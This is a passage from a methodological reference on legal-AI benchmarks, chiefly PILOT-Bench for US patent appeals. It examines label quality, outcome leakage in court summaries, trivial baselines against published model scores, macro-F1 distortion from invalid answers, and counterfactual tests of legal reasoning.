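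Other sources count appeal outcomes differently. In USPTO's *Monthly Appeal Stats September 2025* (2025), the Board affirmed 60.8% of the appeals it disposed of that fiscal year, affirmed 9.0% in part and reversed 29.3%. A patent-eligibility analysis on the legal news site JD Supra treated the examiner as affirmed if the Board upheld the rejection of even one claim. Applied to all appeals, that rule would raise the affirmance rate to 69.8%, because partial affirmances would count as affirmances.

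*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) labels decisions from the office that hears US immigration appeals as "accepted" or "dismissed". It counts a remand, in which the appeals office returns the case for another look, as accepted. That is reasonable because the appeal succeeded, but the applicant has no visa or permit yet and may never get one. PILOT-Bench's coarse labels put remands under "Others" instead.

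A single outcome is useful to a patent attorney deciding whether to appeal, who mostly wants to know whether any claims will survive. For that purpose, "Affirmed" is the right summary of the mug case. A single outcome fits the conclusion step of IRAC less well, because students learn to draw a conclusion on each issue. The Italian tax data of Piccioli and colleagues come closer, because each issue in a judgment has its own outcome, in favour of the taxpayer, the tax authority or neither.

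### When a zero has two meanings

In data from the European Court of Human Rights, the difficulty lies in the labels that a case doesn't have. The court hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The applicants' lawyers choose which articles of the Convention to invoke, and the judges decide on each of them. LexGLUE, a collection of legal classification tasks that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2022, includes two tasks on these cases. In both, the model reads the facts of a case. In one, it has to name the articles the court found violated, and in the other, the articles the applicants alleged were violated.

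Either answer amounts to a row of ones and zeros, one for each article. For Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, the rows might contain the following:

| Case | Alleged | Violated | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shuruk v. Switzerland* | 1 | 1 | A mother claimed a violation and won |
| *Wetjen and Others v. Germany* | 1 | 0 | A group of parents claimed a violation and lost |
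| An invented complaint about an unfair trial | 0 | 0 | Nobody mentioned Article 8 |

A test that uses only the "violated" column treats the last two cases as the same, although in one the court considered Article 8 and ruled against the parents, and in the other it had no Article 8 claim to rule on. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, argue that the usual version of the task ignores half of what courts do. When a claim fails, the decision narrows the law for later applicants. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) calls such a decision a "negative precedent" and treats it as binding on the court, just as a positive one is.

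Valvoda and colleagues trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, and two related models on past cases to predict from the facts which claims succeeded and which failed. With a separate classifier for each outcome, the best micro-F1 was 75.06 out of 100 on successful claims and 10.09 on failed ones, below the 11.12 from random guessing on failed claims.

They then built two models that reflect how a case reaches a judge. The joint model picks one of three answers for each article: claimed and won, claimed and lost, or not claimed. The claim-outcome model works in two stages, first estimating whether a lawyer would invoke the article at all and then whether the judge would agree:

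P(claimed and lost) = P(claimed) × (1 − P(violated, if claimed))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a claim and 0.6 to success if there is a claim, it assigns 0.54 to a win, 0.36 to a loss and 0.10 to no claim.

| Model | Best score on successful claims | Best score on failed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 75.06 | 10.09 |
| Joint model | 77.15 | 21.93 |
| Claim-outcome model | 74.90 | 24.01 |

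Successful claims are more common in the training data overall, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Valvoda and colleagues found that it remained for Articles 8 and 13, where failed claims outnumber successful ones (1,197 to 1,031 for Article 13). On Article 13, the separate classifiers didn't get a single failed claim right.

The *Wetjen* case suggests why. German authorities had taken children into foster care because their religious parents caned them, and the parents invoked Article 8. To a lawyer, the case is closer to *Süß v. Germany*, where the state had stopped a father from seeing his daughter because her parents quarrelled during the visits, than to *Shuruk*. In both *Wetjen* and *Süß*, the state stepped in to protect a child, and the court found no violation. *Shuruk* resembles *Wetjen* on the surface because it also involved religion, alleged violence and a state's intervention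 in a family, but there the court found a violation. The best separate classifiers got *Wetjen* wrong and the best claim-outcome model got it right. Valvoda and colleagues don't attribute this to any understanding of the law. They think the claim-outcome model did better because claims are easy to predict, and its structure then allows for the judge to reject them.

The result also suggests that part of the 75.06 score on violations probably comes from spotting the issue. In the test data, 925 of the 1,034 cases with a claim contain at least one successful claim, so a model that can tell which article a case is about is already close to the right answer. BERT is tiny by current standards, and a recent model might do far better on failed claims, but a benchmark with only the "violated" column couldn't show that improvement.

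Using both LexGLUE columns together separates the second and third rows of the table above, but only if the "alleged" column is complete. Valvoda and colleagues found that the existing labels covered only the main claims in each case, so they searched the court's database for the rest. With the main claims alone, 289 of 991 test cases (29%) had at least one failed claim, compared with 560 of 1,034 (54%) in their own collection. The two collections don't contain exactly the same cases, but a difference that large suggests that many claims were missing from the existing labels.

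PILOT-Bench has the opposite gap. Its issue labels list the grounds in dispute, as the "alleged" column does, but it has no equivalent of the "violated" column to record the outcome on each ground.

### Catch-all labels and lists that don't match

In PILOT-Bench's rule task, called Board Authorities, 77.5% of all labels are "Others". A case can get this label because the record cites a regulation too rare to have its own label, or because it cites only boilerplate, as with the Samsung battery. Jang and colleagues also enter "Others" when the authority field is empty. An empty field is missing data, so a model that answers "Others" there gets credit for predicting that the office recorded nothing. Because the label is so common, it also makes a high score easier to get.

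The Board affirms and reverses examiners under Regulation 41.50(a) even when the field is empty, so "Others" is not a sensible answer for those decisions. The definitions that Jang and colleagues include in the prompt describe 41.50(a) as covering a "merits decision on appeal", which fits the Samsung decision and nearly every other case in the benchmark. A careful lawyer working from those definitions would answer 41.50(a) and lose marks almost every time. To score well, she would have to know which regulations the patent office tends to write down.

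The lists of labels also differ within the paper. The main text gives nine authority labels, including "Others". The list of definitions has ten. It omits "Others" and adds sections 251 (correcting defective patents) and 161 (plant patents) of the patent statute, although the team explains in the text that it chose regulations over statutes. The charts of the models' errors on this task use the list of ten, so they have no row for "Others", which makes up more than three-quarters of the data.

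The outcome labels have a similar problem. Jang and colleagues write that they excluded reexaminations, in which the patent office reviews a patent it has already granted. But ten of their 23 fine outcomes are for reexaminations, and their yearly counts include 274 reexamination decisions out of roughly 18,000, or about 1.5%. If the record for one of these reads "reexam affirmed", the coarse label is "Others", so a model that correctly predicts that the Board sided with the examiner is marked wrong. So few cases can't change accuracy much, but macro-F1 is more sensitive to errors in small categories.

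TeamLab's dataset card shows two sample records with the same case number. One lists the outcome as "Affirmed-in-Part" and the authorities as 41.50 and 41.50(f), while the other lists the outcome as "Affirmed" and the only authority as 41.50. The records may be hand-typed illustrations, but a researcher checking her copy of the data against the documentation would not know which one to trust.

### The rule task and the rule that decides the case

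Even with clean labels, models in the rule task would be predicting procedural provisions rather than the law of obviousness that decides cases like the mug appeal. Some of the labels are connected to the parties' arguments. An applicant who files sworn evidence under Regulation 1.132, say of strong sales, will usually rely on it, so the parties' text should contain a clue. Regulation 41.50(b), however, lets the Board reject a claim on "grounds not involved in the appeal", which by definition neither side has argued. The patent blog ptab.us lists an appeal by a company called R2 Solutions with the entry "103 41.50 112(2)", which appears to mean that the parties disputed obviousness and the Board then added a clarity rejection. A model that reads only the arguments about obviousness cannot infer the added rejection from them.

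The claims might help, since a model could notice that one of them is vague, but PILOT-Bench includes them in only one version of the input. Even then, the model would have to guess whether the panel would add a new ground of rejection. The Board may add one but doesn't have to, so two panels could reasonably treat the same vague claim differently, and the USPTO warns readers not to infer anything when the Board doesn't add one. The outcome task has the same problem, because three of its six named coarse outcomes contain the words "with New Ground of Rejection".

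Regulation 41.50(f) is an even odder label. Under its current text in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the usual extensions of time don't apply to the deadlines after a Board decision, and Board decisions often end with a standard sentence saying so. The rule has no bearing on whether an invention is obvious, yet it is one of the two authorities in TeamLab's first sample record, an obviousness case. Jang and colleagues removed section 134 because it was boilerplate, and the same reasoning would remove 41.50(f).

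Knowing an agency's procedure is part of practising law there. A patent attorney who doesn't recognise a new ground of rejection, for example, may miss the two-month deadline for responding to it. But a test of that knowledge would give the model the Board's decision and require it to identify the applicant's next options. PILOT-Bench withholds the decision and has the model guess which procedural rules the Board cited in it.

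### Arguments written down after the decision

A label is also only a fair answer if the model could have worked it out from the input. PILOT-Bench's input is the Board's after-the-fact summary of each side's case, which a language model sorted by speaker. That model might well file a sentence such as "Appellant does not dispute that the bottle has a heat sensor" under the appellant's arguments, because it is about the appellant. But no appellant would put it in a brief. It is the Board's observation that the inventor has left a point undefended, and it hints at the result.

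In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) made this objection to research on predicting court decisions. They surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% actually predicted decisions. Often the input came from the published judgment, which doesn't exist until the court has decided. A system that works on such texts may be useless to a lawyer whose case is still undecided.

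The human rights data have this weakness too. The "facts" that Valvoda and colleagues use as input are the judges' description of what happened. They use only the facts on the grounds that these, unlike the lawyers' claims, are available before the court takes up a case, but the judges' description is written later. The court in *Wetjen* was about to find no violation, so it had good reason to describe the caning in detail. The parents might have begun their account with the morning when officials took their children away.

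Dou and colleagues took more care with their immigration appeals. Because the analysis section of a decision reveals the result, they had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write a summary of only the facts, which people then revised. Human revision is practical for 242 cases but much less so for PILOT-Bench's 15,482. It also can't restore facts that the appeals office left out of its decision.

Better inputs exist for patent appeals. According to Jang and colleagues, the applicant files an appeal brief, the examiner files an answer, and the applicant may file a reply, all before the Board decides. The USPTO says appeal records are generally open to the public. A benchmark could use those documents instead of the summaries, although they are probably longer and somebody would have to collect them.

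The seriousness of the problem depends on how the score is used. Jang and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of whether a model can compare conflicting arguments, and a model can do that with a summary, just as a law student can with a casebook. The main danger for that use is a hint in the wording, which might let a model get the answer without weighing the arguments. The problem is bigger for anyone who wants to predict how a model would do on next month's appeals, because the summaries for those appeals don't exist yet.

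### Lawyers who read the same case differently

All of these corrections assume that a careful lawyer could identify the right label. Piccioli and colleagues tested agreement by having two experts with doctorates in tax law independently list the legal issues in the same 20 Italian judgments. The experts had first written the guidelines together and practised on 20 other judgments. One found 47 issues and the other 37, and all 37 were on the longer list.

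If the longer list were the official record and the second expert took the test, she would have 37 true positives, no false positives and 10 false negatives, for an F1 of 74/84 = 0.88. A model that scored 0.88 against the same record would be doing as well as a specialist. The choice of expert also changes a model's score. Piccioli and colleagues' system, which uses the language model DeepSeek V3, scored 0.84 against the shorter list and 0.73 against the longer one for the same output. With only 20 judgments, both figures are imprecise, but the difference between them comes entirely from the labels.

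The two experts' lists of the legal sources relevant to each issue matched almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.97, but they disagreed about which points in a judgment were separate issues. This problem probably affects PILOT-Bench less, because its issue labels are a fixed list of statutory sections and the examiner has usually named the section.

Lawyers also disagree about reasons. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) had two specialists in human rights law mark the passages in the facts of a case that supported the outcome. The two agreed only weakly, mainly because the task left too much of the legal context unstated and each had to fill it in. This matters for any plan to add labels for the application step, because those labels would have to record reasons.

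Judges disagree as well, and they publish their disagreements. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024), Xu and colleagues collected the votes of individual judges at the European Court of Human Rights and compared them with how confident models were in their predictions. The models' confidence matched the judges' divisions only to a limited extent. PILOT-Bench couldn't support this comparison as it stands, because Jang and colleagues removed dissents and concurrences.

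Labelling a case by the majority's decision makes legal sense, since the majority decides the case. But a model that sides with a well-argued dissent then scores zero, just like a model that misread the file. Some outcomes may also depend on who sat on the panel. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) uses 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where children should live to test whether the individual judge influences the result. The patent office's metadata include the names of the panel judges, so researchers could run the same test on the Board. If the judge did influence the result, no model could reach a perfect score from the arguments alone, and a score that looked low might be close to the best possible.

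### What a label audit would involve

Some repairs can be made without a lawyer. A script could separate empty authority fields from rare regulations and drop 41.50(f). The team could also publish one list of labels and use it in the prompts, the scoring and the charts.

The rest requires people to read decisions. A random sample of 400 cases would be enough for a first estimate. If 10% of the labels in the sample were wrong, the margin of error would be about plus or minus three percentage points. PILOT-Bench uses two sections of each decision, which together average nearly 1,900 words. At 250 words a minute, one reader would need about 50 hours to read the sample, not counting time to write anything down. That is a lot of time, but far less than labelling 15,482 cases by hand would take. A random sample would contain few of the rare labels, so the auditors should add cases with remands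 or new grounds of rejection.

Two patent lawyers would read each decision without seeing its label. For every claim and every ground, they would note whether the Board upheld the rejection, reversed it, left it undecided or added it. A script could then work out the case-level outcome under the office's counting rule and compare it with the label. This would show how often the labels are wrong, and how often a case correctly labeled "Affirmed" includes a ground on which the applicant won. The lawyers should compare notes only after both have finished, as Piccioli and colleagues' experts did, because their rate of agreement is the best available estimate of how well anyone could do on this task.

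The same readers could check the sorting of sentences by speaker and mark any that give away the result. For perhaps 100 of the cases, the auditors should collect the original briefs and run the models on both the briefs and the Board's summaries. If scores fell sharply with the briefs, the summaries had probably been helping. Scores could also fall because longer documents are harder to read, so a fair comparison would need summaries of the briefs by someone who didn't know the outcome.

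Finally, the auditors should score the models again on the corrected sample. Wrong labels do the most harm when they raise the scores of one kind of model more than another, for instance models that often answer "Others". If every model's score changes by about the same amount, the published ranking could still be right even though the scores were wrong.

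## What the scores show beside trivial answers

A reader can compare the published scores with a trivial baseline that gives every case the same answer. Jang and colleagues report no such baseline for PILOT-Bench, but they publish how common each label is, which is enough to work one out. The baselines and corrected scores below are this reference's own calculations from their figures, and they assume that the published label shares hold for the 15,482 tested cases. Unless stated otherwise, the models' scores are for the default input, which gives each side's arguments separately.

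The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The baselines don't depend on the model, so they will apply to any later test on the same cases and labels.

### Predicting the outcome

In the fine version of the outcome task, 53.6% of the labels are "Affirmed", so a model that always gave that answer would have an accuracy of 0.536.

| Model | Accuracy (fine) | Balanced accuracy (coarse) | Macro-F1 (coarse) |
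|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Affirmed" | 0.536 | 0.143 | 0.100 |
| o3 | 0.592 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.566 | 0.211 | 0.212 |
| Solar Pro 2 | 0.537 | 0.162 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.505 | 0.227 | 0.237 |
| GPT-4o | 0.492 | 0.199 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.479 | 0.174 | 0.169 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.436 | 0.164 | 0.155 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.124 | 0.159 | 0.076 |
| T5Gemma (2B) | 0.042 | 0.218 | 0.050 |

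The last two columns use the coarse version, which has seven possible answers including "Others". The fixed answer is correct for every "Affirmed" case and no others, so its balanced accuracy is 1/7 = 0.143. Its F1 is 2 × 0.535 / 1.535 = 0.70 on "Affirmed" and zero on the other six outcomes, so its macro-F1 is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

Only o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 clearly beat the fixed answer of "Affirmed" on accuracy. o3's lead of 5.6 points, or about 860 appeals, is far too large to be chance. Upstage's Solar Pro 2 ties with the fixed answer and stays close to it in the other columns, so it probably answered "Affirmed" almost every time. The other six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, would have been right more often if they had always answered "Affirmed".

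Those models may still have learned something from the arguments. Suppose that out of 100 appeals the Board affirmed 54, reversed 30 and did something else in 16. A model correctly answers "Reversed" in 20 of the 30 reversals, but also gives that answer in 20 of the 54 affirmances. It gets 34 + 20 = 54 cases right, the same number as always answering "Affirmed". Yet it answers "Reversed" in 67% of the reversals and only 37% of the affirmances, so it can partly tell them apart.

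The fixed answer also has an unfair advantage, because whoever chose it already knew which outcome was most common, while the models received no solved examples or statistics. If the prompt had mentioned that the Board affirms more than half the time, Gemini's accuracy might have risen even if it weighed arguments no better. Random guesses that matched the frequency of each outcome would be right in about 39% of cases (0.536² + 0.298² + 0.108² = 0.388, with the rare outcomes adding almost nothing). Gemini and GPT-4o both beat that by more than ten points.

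A model can't raise its balanced accuracy just by knowing which outcome is most common. If it ignores the cases and answers "Affirmed" 60% of the time and "Reversed" 40% of the time, it will correctly label about 60% of the affirmances and 40% of the reversals, and its balanced accuracy is again (0.6 + 0.4) / 7 = 0.143. Any other mix of answers gives the same result on average. Gemini's balanced accuracy of 0.227 is therefore evidence that its answers depend on the arguments, even though its accuracy is below the baseline.

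Balanced accuracy isn't enough either. T5Gemma, a very small Google model, got 2.5% of the coarse outcomes right, yet its balanced accuracy of 0.218 is higher than o3's. It must have given rare answers so often that it got many of the rare cases right and nearly all the common ones wrong. Macro-F1 also penalizes false alarms, and T5Gemma's macro-F1 is half that of the fixed answer.

The better models outperform trivial answers, but only modestly. A model that classified "Affirmed", "Reversed" and "Affirmed-in-Part" perfectly and failed on every other class would have a macro-F1 of about 3/7 = 0.43, while the best model reaches 0.24. Some of that 0.24 may come from hints in the Board's summaries.

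*The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026) later tested some of the same appeals without using the summaries. In it, 14 simulated patent examiners decided 100 PILOT-Bench cases from the patent application and the cited prior art. All 14 ran on the model Qwen3-235B, with different settings for traits such as strictness. At least one of them agreed with the Board in 99 of the 100 cases. But the two most lenient examiners sided with the applicant 99.5% of the time, and the four strictest rejected more than 90% of the time, so at least one of these six would agree with almost any decision. Jang and colleagues concede that agreement from at least one examiner is weak evidence on its own.

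The average rejection rates are more informative. The simulated examiners rejected 61.3% of the time when the Board had affirmed the rejection and 56.6% when it had reversed, a gap of only 4.7 points. Even if the gap came entirely from the eight moderate examiners, it would be only 4.7 × 14 / 8 = 8.2 points for them. With 100 cases, the gap could also be due to chance. The study was designed to show how examiners differ, not to predict the Board, and it deliberately included many reversals. Still, its results give no sign that a model can easily predict the outcome from the patent documents alone.

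The baseline also changes over time. Going by USPTO figures, always answering "Affirmed" would have scored 0.599 on appeals the Board decided between October 2025 and May 2026, which is higher than o3's score on the older appeals in PILOT-Bench. An accuracy of 59% could therefore be modestly better than the baseline or no better, depending on which years the cases come from.

### Predicting the rule

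On the rule task, a fixed answer beats every model. "Others" makes up 77.5% of the labels. Suppose that N cases have L labels between them. A model that always answers "Others" gives N answers, of which 0.775L are right, so

micro-F1 = 2 × 0.775L / (N + L)

Every case has at least one label, since an empty field counts as "Others", so L is at least N and the fixed answer scores at least 0.775. The best model in the default setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 0.692.

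The published scores are also enough to calculate L, the average number of recorded labels per case. Hamming loss is the share of yes/no label decisions that a model gets wrong, and each case has nine. Gemini's loss is 0.0725, so it makes 0.0725 × 9 = 0.65 errors per case. Its recall is 0.600, so it misses 0.400 labels for each recorded one. Its precision is 0.816, so it also adds 0.600 / 0.816 − 0.600 = 0.135 wrong labels for each recorded one, for a total of 0.535 errors per recorded label. Dividing 0.65 by 0.535 gives about 1.22 labels per case, and GPT-4o's scores give the same number.

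The cases average 1.22 labels each, and 77.5% of all labels are "Others". Always answering "Others" therefore gives a micro-F1 of 2 × 0.775 × 1.22 / 2.22 = 0.85. It also gives an exact match of at least 72.5%, because the remaining labels average 0.225 × 1.22 = 0.275 per case, so at most 27.5% of cases can have one.

| Model | Exact match | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Others" | at least 0.725 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
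| GPT-4o | 0.631 | 0.652 | 0.259 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.591 | 0.692 | 0.267 |

Jang and colleagues also tried two other versions of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest micro-F1 in any version when the two sides' arguments were merged into one text, but its score of 0.803 is still below 0.85.

These scores are poor evidence for Jang and colleagues' conclusion that all the models struggle with mapping arguments to procedural rules, though the conclusion may be right. Gemini missed 40% of the recorded labels. Only 22.5% of labels are something other than "Others", so at least 17.5% of all labels must be "Others" labels that it missed, which is about 3,300 appeals. A careful lawyer who answered 41.50(a), as the prompt's definitions suggest, would miss them too. Gemini does find some of the rarer regulations, since its macro-F1 is more than twice the fixed answer's.

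### Finding the issue

On the issue task, the models score higher than a baseline that always answers §103, the most common label at 57.7% of the total. By the same formula, the baseline's micro-F1 is 2 × 0.577L / (N + L), where N is the number of cases and L is the number of labels. That is 0.58 if every case has one label. It can't exceed 0.73, because each case can have §103 at most once, so L is at most N / 0.577.

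The Hamming loss narrows this range again. For each recorded label, o3 on average misses 0.138 and adds 0.302 wrong ones, or 0.440 errors. Its Hamming loss of 0.1036 over five labels means 0.518 errors per case, so a case has 0.518 / 0.440 = 1.18 recorded labels on average. The fixed answer's micro-F1 is then about 0.62, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the five commercial models and Qwen3.

That is a real gain over a weak baseline. The examiner usually states the section number, so a script that lists every section number in the input would be a fairer baseline. If that script scored close to 0.80, the task would mostly test whether a model can find a number in a text.

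The models' results look less favourable on exact match. The best score is o3's 0.596, and those six models all fall between 0.556 and 0.596. About 0.577 × 1.18 = 68% of cases have §103 among their labels. Cases average 1.18 labels, so at most 18% can have more than one. §103 is therefore the complete correct answer in between 50% and 68% of cases. Jang and colleagues' published numbers don't allow a narrower range, so it isn't clear that any model beats the fixed answer.

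In at least 60% of the cases where o3 failed exact match, it gave every recorded issue and added one or more that the record doesn't have. The 15,482 tested cases average 1.18 labels each, or about 18,200 in total. With a recall of 0.862, o3 missed about 2,500 of these labels. It failed exact match in about 6,260 cases. Even if each missed label was in a different case, o3 missed nothing in about 3,750 of these failures.

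These additions could be correct. In the mug appeal, the database might list only §103 although the Board also ruled on clarity. The answer "§103, §112" would then be marked wrong even though it was more complete than the record. This is plausible because the cases have few labels. IPWatchdog estimated that 35% to 45% of appeals involve more than one ground of rejection, while at most 18% of PILOT-Bench's cases have more than one issue label. Part of the difference arises because two obviousness rejections based on different prior art count as two grounds but one section. It is unclear whether that explains all of it.

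The models could also be wrong. The text may mention a clarity rejection that the examiner later withdrew, and a model that lists every section mentioned would include it. The models' similar scores don't show whether they are right, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

Sentences lost in sorting are less likely to explain the extra labels, because a model that doesn't see an argument will usually miss an issue rather than add one. They could explain some of the 2,500 missed labels. But cases missing a whole side can't explain much, because they make up at most 4.9% of the decisions and o3 fails in 40% of its cases.

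A researcher could separate these causes without labelling the whole dataset by starting with the cases where o3, Gemini and Claude all add the same section. In these cases, either the record is incomplete or something in the text misleads all three models. If each model adds a different section, model error is more likely. Two patent lawyers could then read perhaps 100 of the cases where the models agree and check whether the Board ruled on the added section.

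To test for sorting errors, she could run the same models on the full decision. TeamLab's published data include the Board's opinion for each case, so she would need no new documents. If a model predicts a label from the full text that it missed before, the label was probably lost in sorting. The full text gives away the outcome, but the test is only meant to show why a model missed an issue.

### How invalid answers distort macro-F1

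Macro-F1 is the usual correction when one label dominates, and it did show some signal on the outcome and rule tasks. But the score depends on how many labels are averaged, and in PILOT-Bench that number seems to vary by model.

Claude Sonnet 4's published macro-F1 on the issue task is 0.546, far below GPT-4o's 0.652, although Claude is slightly ahead on exact match and micro-F1. Claude's macro-F1 may be low because the scoring included a sixth label, although the task has only five. Claude makes 0.455 errors per recorded label, or 0.536 per case at 1.18 labels per case. Dividing that by its published Hamming loss of 0.0893 gives six decisions per case.

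The sixth label is probably an invalid answer. Jang and colleagues note that Claude sometimes returned "unknown" instead of a section number. According to TeamLab's code documentation, *PILOT-Bench Classification*, the scripts use the scikit-learn library, average F1 over all labels with equal weight, and count undefined scores as zero. If a script builds its list of labels from the models' answers as well as the record, "unknown" becomes a label. It never occurs in the record, so its F1 is zero, and the sum of the five real scores is divided by six. Multiplying Claude's score by 6/5 reverses this and gives 0.655, about the same as GPT-4o's.

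The same calculation for the other models gives whole numbers of labels, which is strong evidence for this explanation.

| Model | Labels in the average | Published macro-F1 | Macro-F1 over the five real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 0.546 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.652 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 6 | 0.525 | 0.630 |
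| Solar Pro 2 | 6 | 0.524 | 0.629 |
| Mistral (7B) | 12 | 0.211 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 21 | 0.105 | 0.441 |
| T5Gemma (2B) | 5 | 0.385 | 0.385 |

When Jang and colleagues merged the two sides' arguments, Solar Pro 2's macro-F1 barely changed. The reported score rose from 0.524 to 0.625, but the corrected score before merging is 0.629. The merged score apparently needs no correction, because its Hamming loss implies only five labels and therefore no invalid answers.

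Invalid answers should lower a model's scores, and they already do. A model that answers "unknown" misses the correct label, which lowers its recall, micro-F1 and exact match. Including "unknown" as a class in the macro-F1 average adds a second penalty, which depends on how many kinds of invalid answer the model gives and not on how often it gives them. One stray answer in 15,482 cases would cut macro-F1 by a sixth, and a thousand identical ones would add no more to this second penalty.

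T5Gemma is an extreme example of this effect. When Jang and colleagues added the patent claims to the input, the model often copied pieces of them into its answers. Its micro-F1 rose slightly, from 0.447 to 0.455, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.385 to 0.002. With the claims added, its Hamming loss implies an average over roughly 840 labels.

Hamming loss has the opposite problem. Each invalid label adds another yes/no decision to every case, and the model gets nearly all of these right by not giving that label. Llama's loss of 0.066 is the best in the default setting, well below o3's 0.104. Over only the five real labels, it would be 0.066 × 21/5 = 0.28, far worse than o3's.

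Some invalid answers contain the right answer. On the rule task, commercial models sometimes cited regulations that aren't on the list, such as 1.104. Jang and colleagues say these belong under "Others", but the script seems to have counted them as separate labels. The scores of o3 imply 14 labels instead of nine. Correcting the count to nine raises o3's macro-F1 from 0.194 to 0.302, above Gemini's 0.267. Converting the regulations to "Others" before scoring would probably raise its micro-F1 too. On the issue task, a script could likewise read "102(b)" as "102".

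Even a corrected macro-F1 can make a model look better than it is. Jang and colleagues found that T5Gemma often answered the issue question with all five labels at once, which explains its recall of 0.927 and its precision of 0.295. A model that did this for every case would have perfect recall, and its F1 on a label that occurs in a share p of cases would be 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.81 for §103, 0.32 for §102, 0.28 for §112, 0.21 for §101 and 0.04 for "Others". The average is 0.33, not far below T5Gemma's 0.385. Always answering §103 has a macro-F1 of only 0.81 / 5 = 0.16. The best trivial answer on macro-F1 is therefore different from the best one on micro-F1.

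### What a benchmark should report

A benchmark paper should find the best trivial answer for each metric and report its score next to the models' scores. *DRAssist* (2025), a test of language models on legal disputes, comes close to this by including a majority baseline and a random baseline for each kind of prediction. The majority baseline for its insurance disputes, for example, always picks the insured party as the stronger side. For a task like issue-spotting, a paper should also include a keyword search baseline, because a fixed answer is too easy to beat.

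Papers should report precision, recall and the number of cases for each label. PILOT-Bench's coloured charts show which labels a model confuses, but readers can't get exact scores from them. A table would show whether o3's lead on outcomes comes from recognising reversals or from answering "Affirmed" more often. Macro-F1 is still a useful summary if a paper fixes the list of labels in advance and uses it for every model. The share of invalid answers should have its own column, so that readers don't mistake formatting errors for legal ones.

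Outcome scores should also be reported with the affirmance rate for the same years, and preferably broken down by year. PILOT-Bench's cases span 2009 to 2024, and a model might score above the fixed answer in some years and below it in others.

Finally, the researchers should publish each model's answers so that anyone can recompute the scores, apply a different rule for invalid answers, or rescore the models after a label audit. Simple errors would also be easier to find. When the input includes the claims, the main results give Gemini a macro-F1 of 0.485 on fine outcomes and a weighted F1, which counts common outcomes more heavily, of 0.143. The appendix reverses these numbers, which must be correct, because Gemini's macro-F1 in the default version is 0.164. A reader who saw only the main table would think that adding the claims had tripled Gemini's score on rare outcomes.

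## Changing the input on purpose: experiments that separate reasoning from pattern-matching

Even a full list of a model's answers would not show whether the model reached "Affirmed" in the mug appeal by comparing the mug with the bottle or by matching a familiar pattern. An experimenter can tell by changing the file and checking whether the answer changes.

### What a reasoner should do

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) divides changes to a legal problem into "should-change" ones, which affect something the law treats as decisive, and "should-not-change" ones, which affect something with no legal weight. A model that reasons from rules and facts should respond to the first kind and ignore the second.

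| Change to the mug appeal | What should happen to the obviousness rejection |
|---|---|
| The baby bottle has a warning light but no heat sensor | It fails, because neither earlier product has the sensor |
| A new statute limits prior art to the inventor's own field | It fails, because the bottle no longer counts |
| The mug is green | Nothing |
| The file misspells the inventor's name | Nothing |

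A model that relies on surface patterns may still answer "Affirmed" after the sensor is removed, or change its answer because the colour changed. The steps in a model's reasoning should also agree with each other. If it decides that the bottle doesn't count as prior art, it shouldn't then find the mug obvious because of the bottle.

Researchers now build such pairs in large numbers. *PROSE* (2026) uses a language model to turn the facts of a guilty case into those of an innocent one by changing a single element of the offence and keeping everything else. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) replaces legally irrelevant details in real judicial documents, which should leave the answer unchanged. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) changes the law instead of the facts, presenting the same human rights case once under Article 8 (private and family life) and once under Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment).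 An unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a failure here, because both articles may lead to the same result, so cases where the correct answers differ give clearer evidence.

One objection is that lawyers recognise patterns too. Hutcheson waited for his hunch, and Berger's research attributes that kind of intuition to memory. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) reply in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* that arguing from precedent is more than simple pattern-matching, since a lawyer has to turn specific facts into legal concepts and weigh conflicting evidence. But an experienced lawyer may also do much of that by recognising patterns.

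The contrast between reasoning and pattern-matching still holds if it concerns what an answer depends on rather than what happens in anyone's head. A patent lawyer who sees at a glance that the mug is obvious has recognised a combination of legally relevant facts, and her answer would change if someone took the sensor out of the bottle. A model that passed enough tests of this kind would deserve the same credit, however it reached its answers.

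People sometimes fail such tests too. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, federal judges responded to the defendant's irrelevant characteristics but not to the precedent. A model that fails may be no worse than a judge, but the only way to find out is to give lawyers the same altered cases.

### PILOT-Bench's three versions of the input

Jang and colleagues ran every model on three versions of each appeal: the default input, one that merges the two sides' arguments into a single text, and one that adds the patent claims to the default. The correct label is the same in all three, because it belongs to the case. These are the exact-match scores:

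| Model | Issue: separate | Issue: merged | Issue: claims added | Rule: separate | Rule: merged | Rule: claims added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.596 | 0.594 | 0.595 | 0.530 | 0.646 | 0.248 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.587 | 0.588 | 0.587 | 0.495 | 0.776 | 0.203 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.491 |
| GPT-4o | 0.575 | 0.552 | 0.566 | 0.631 | 0.603 | 0.004 |

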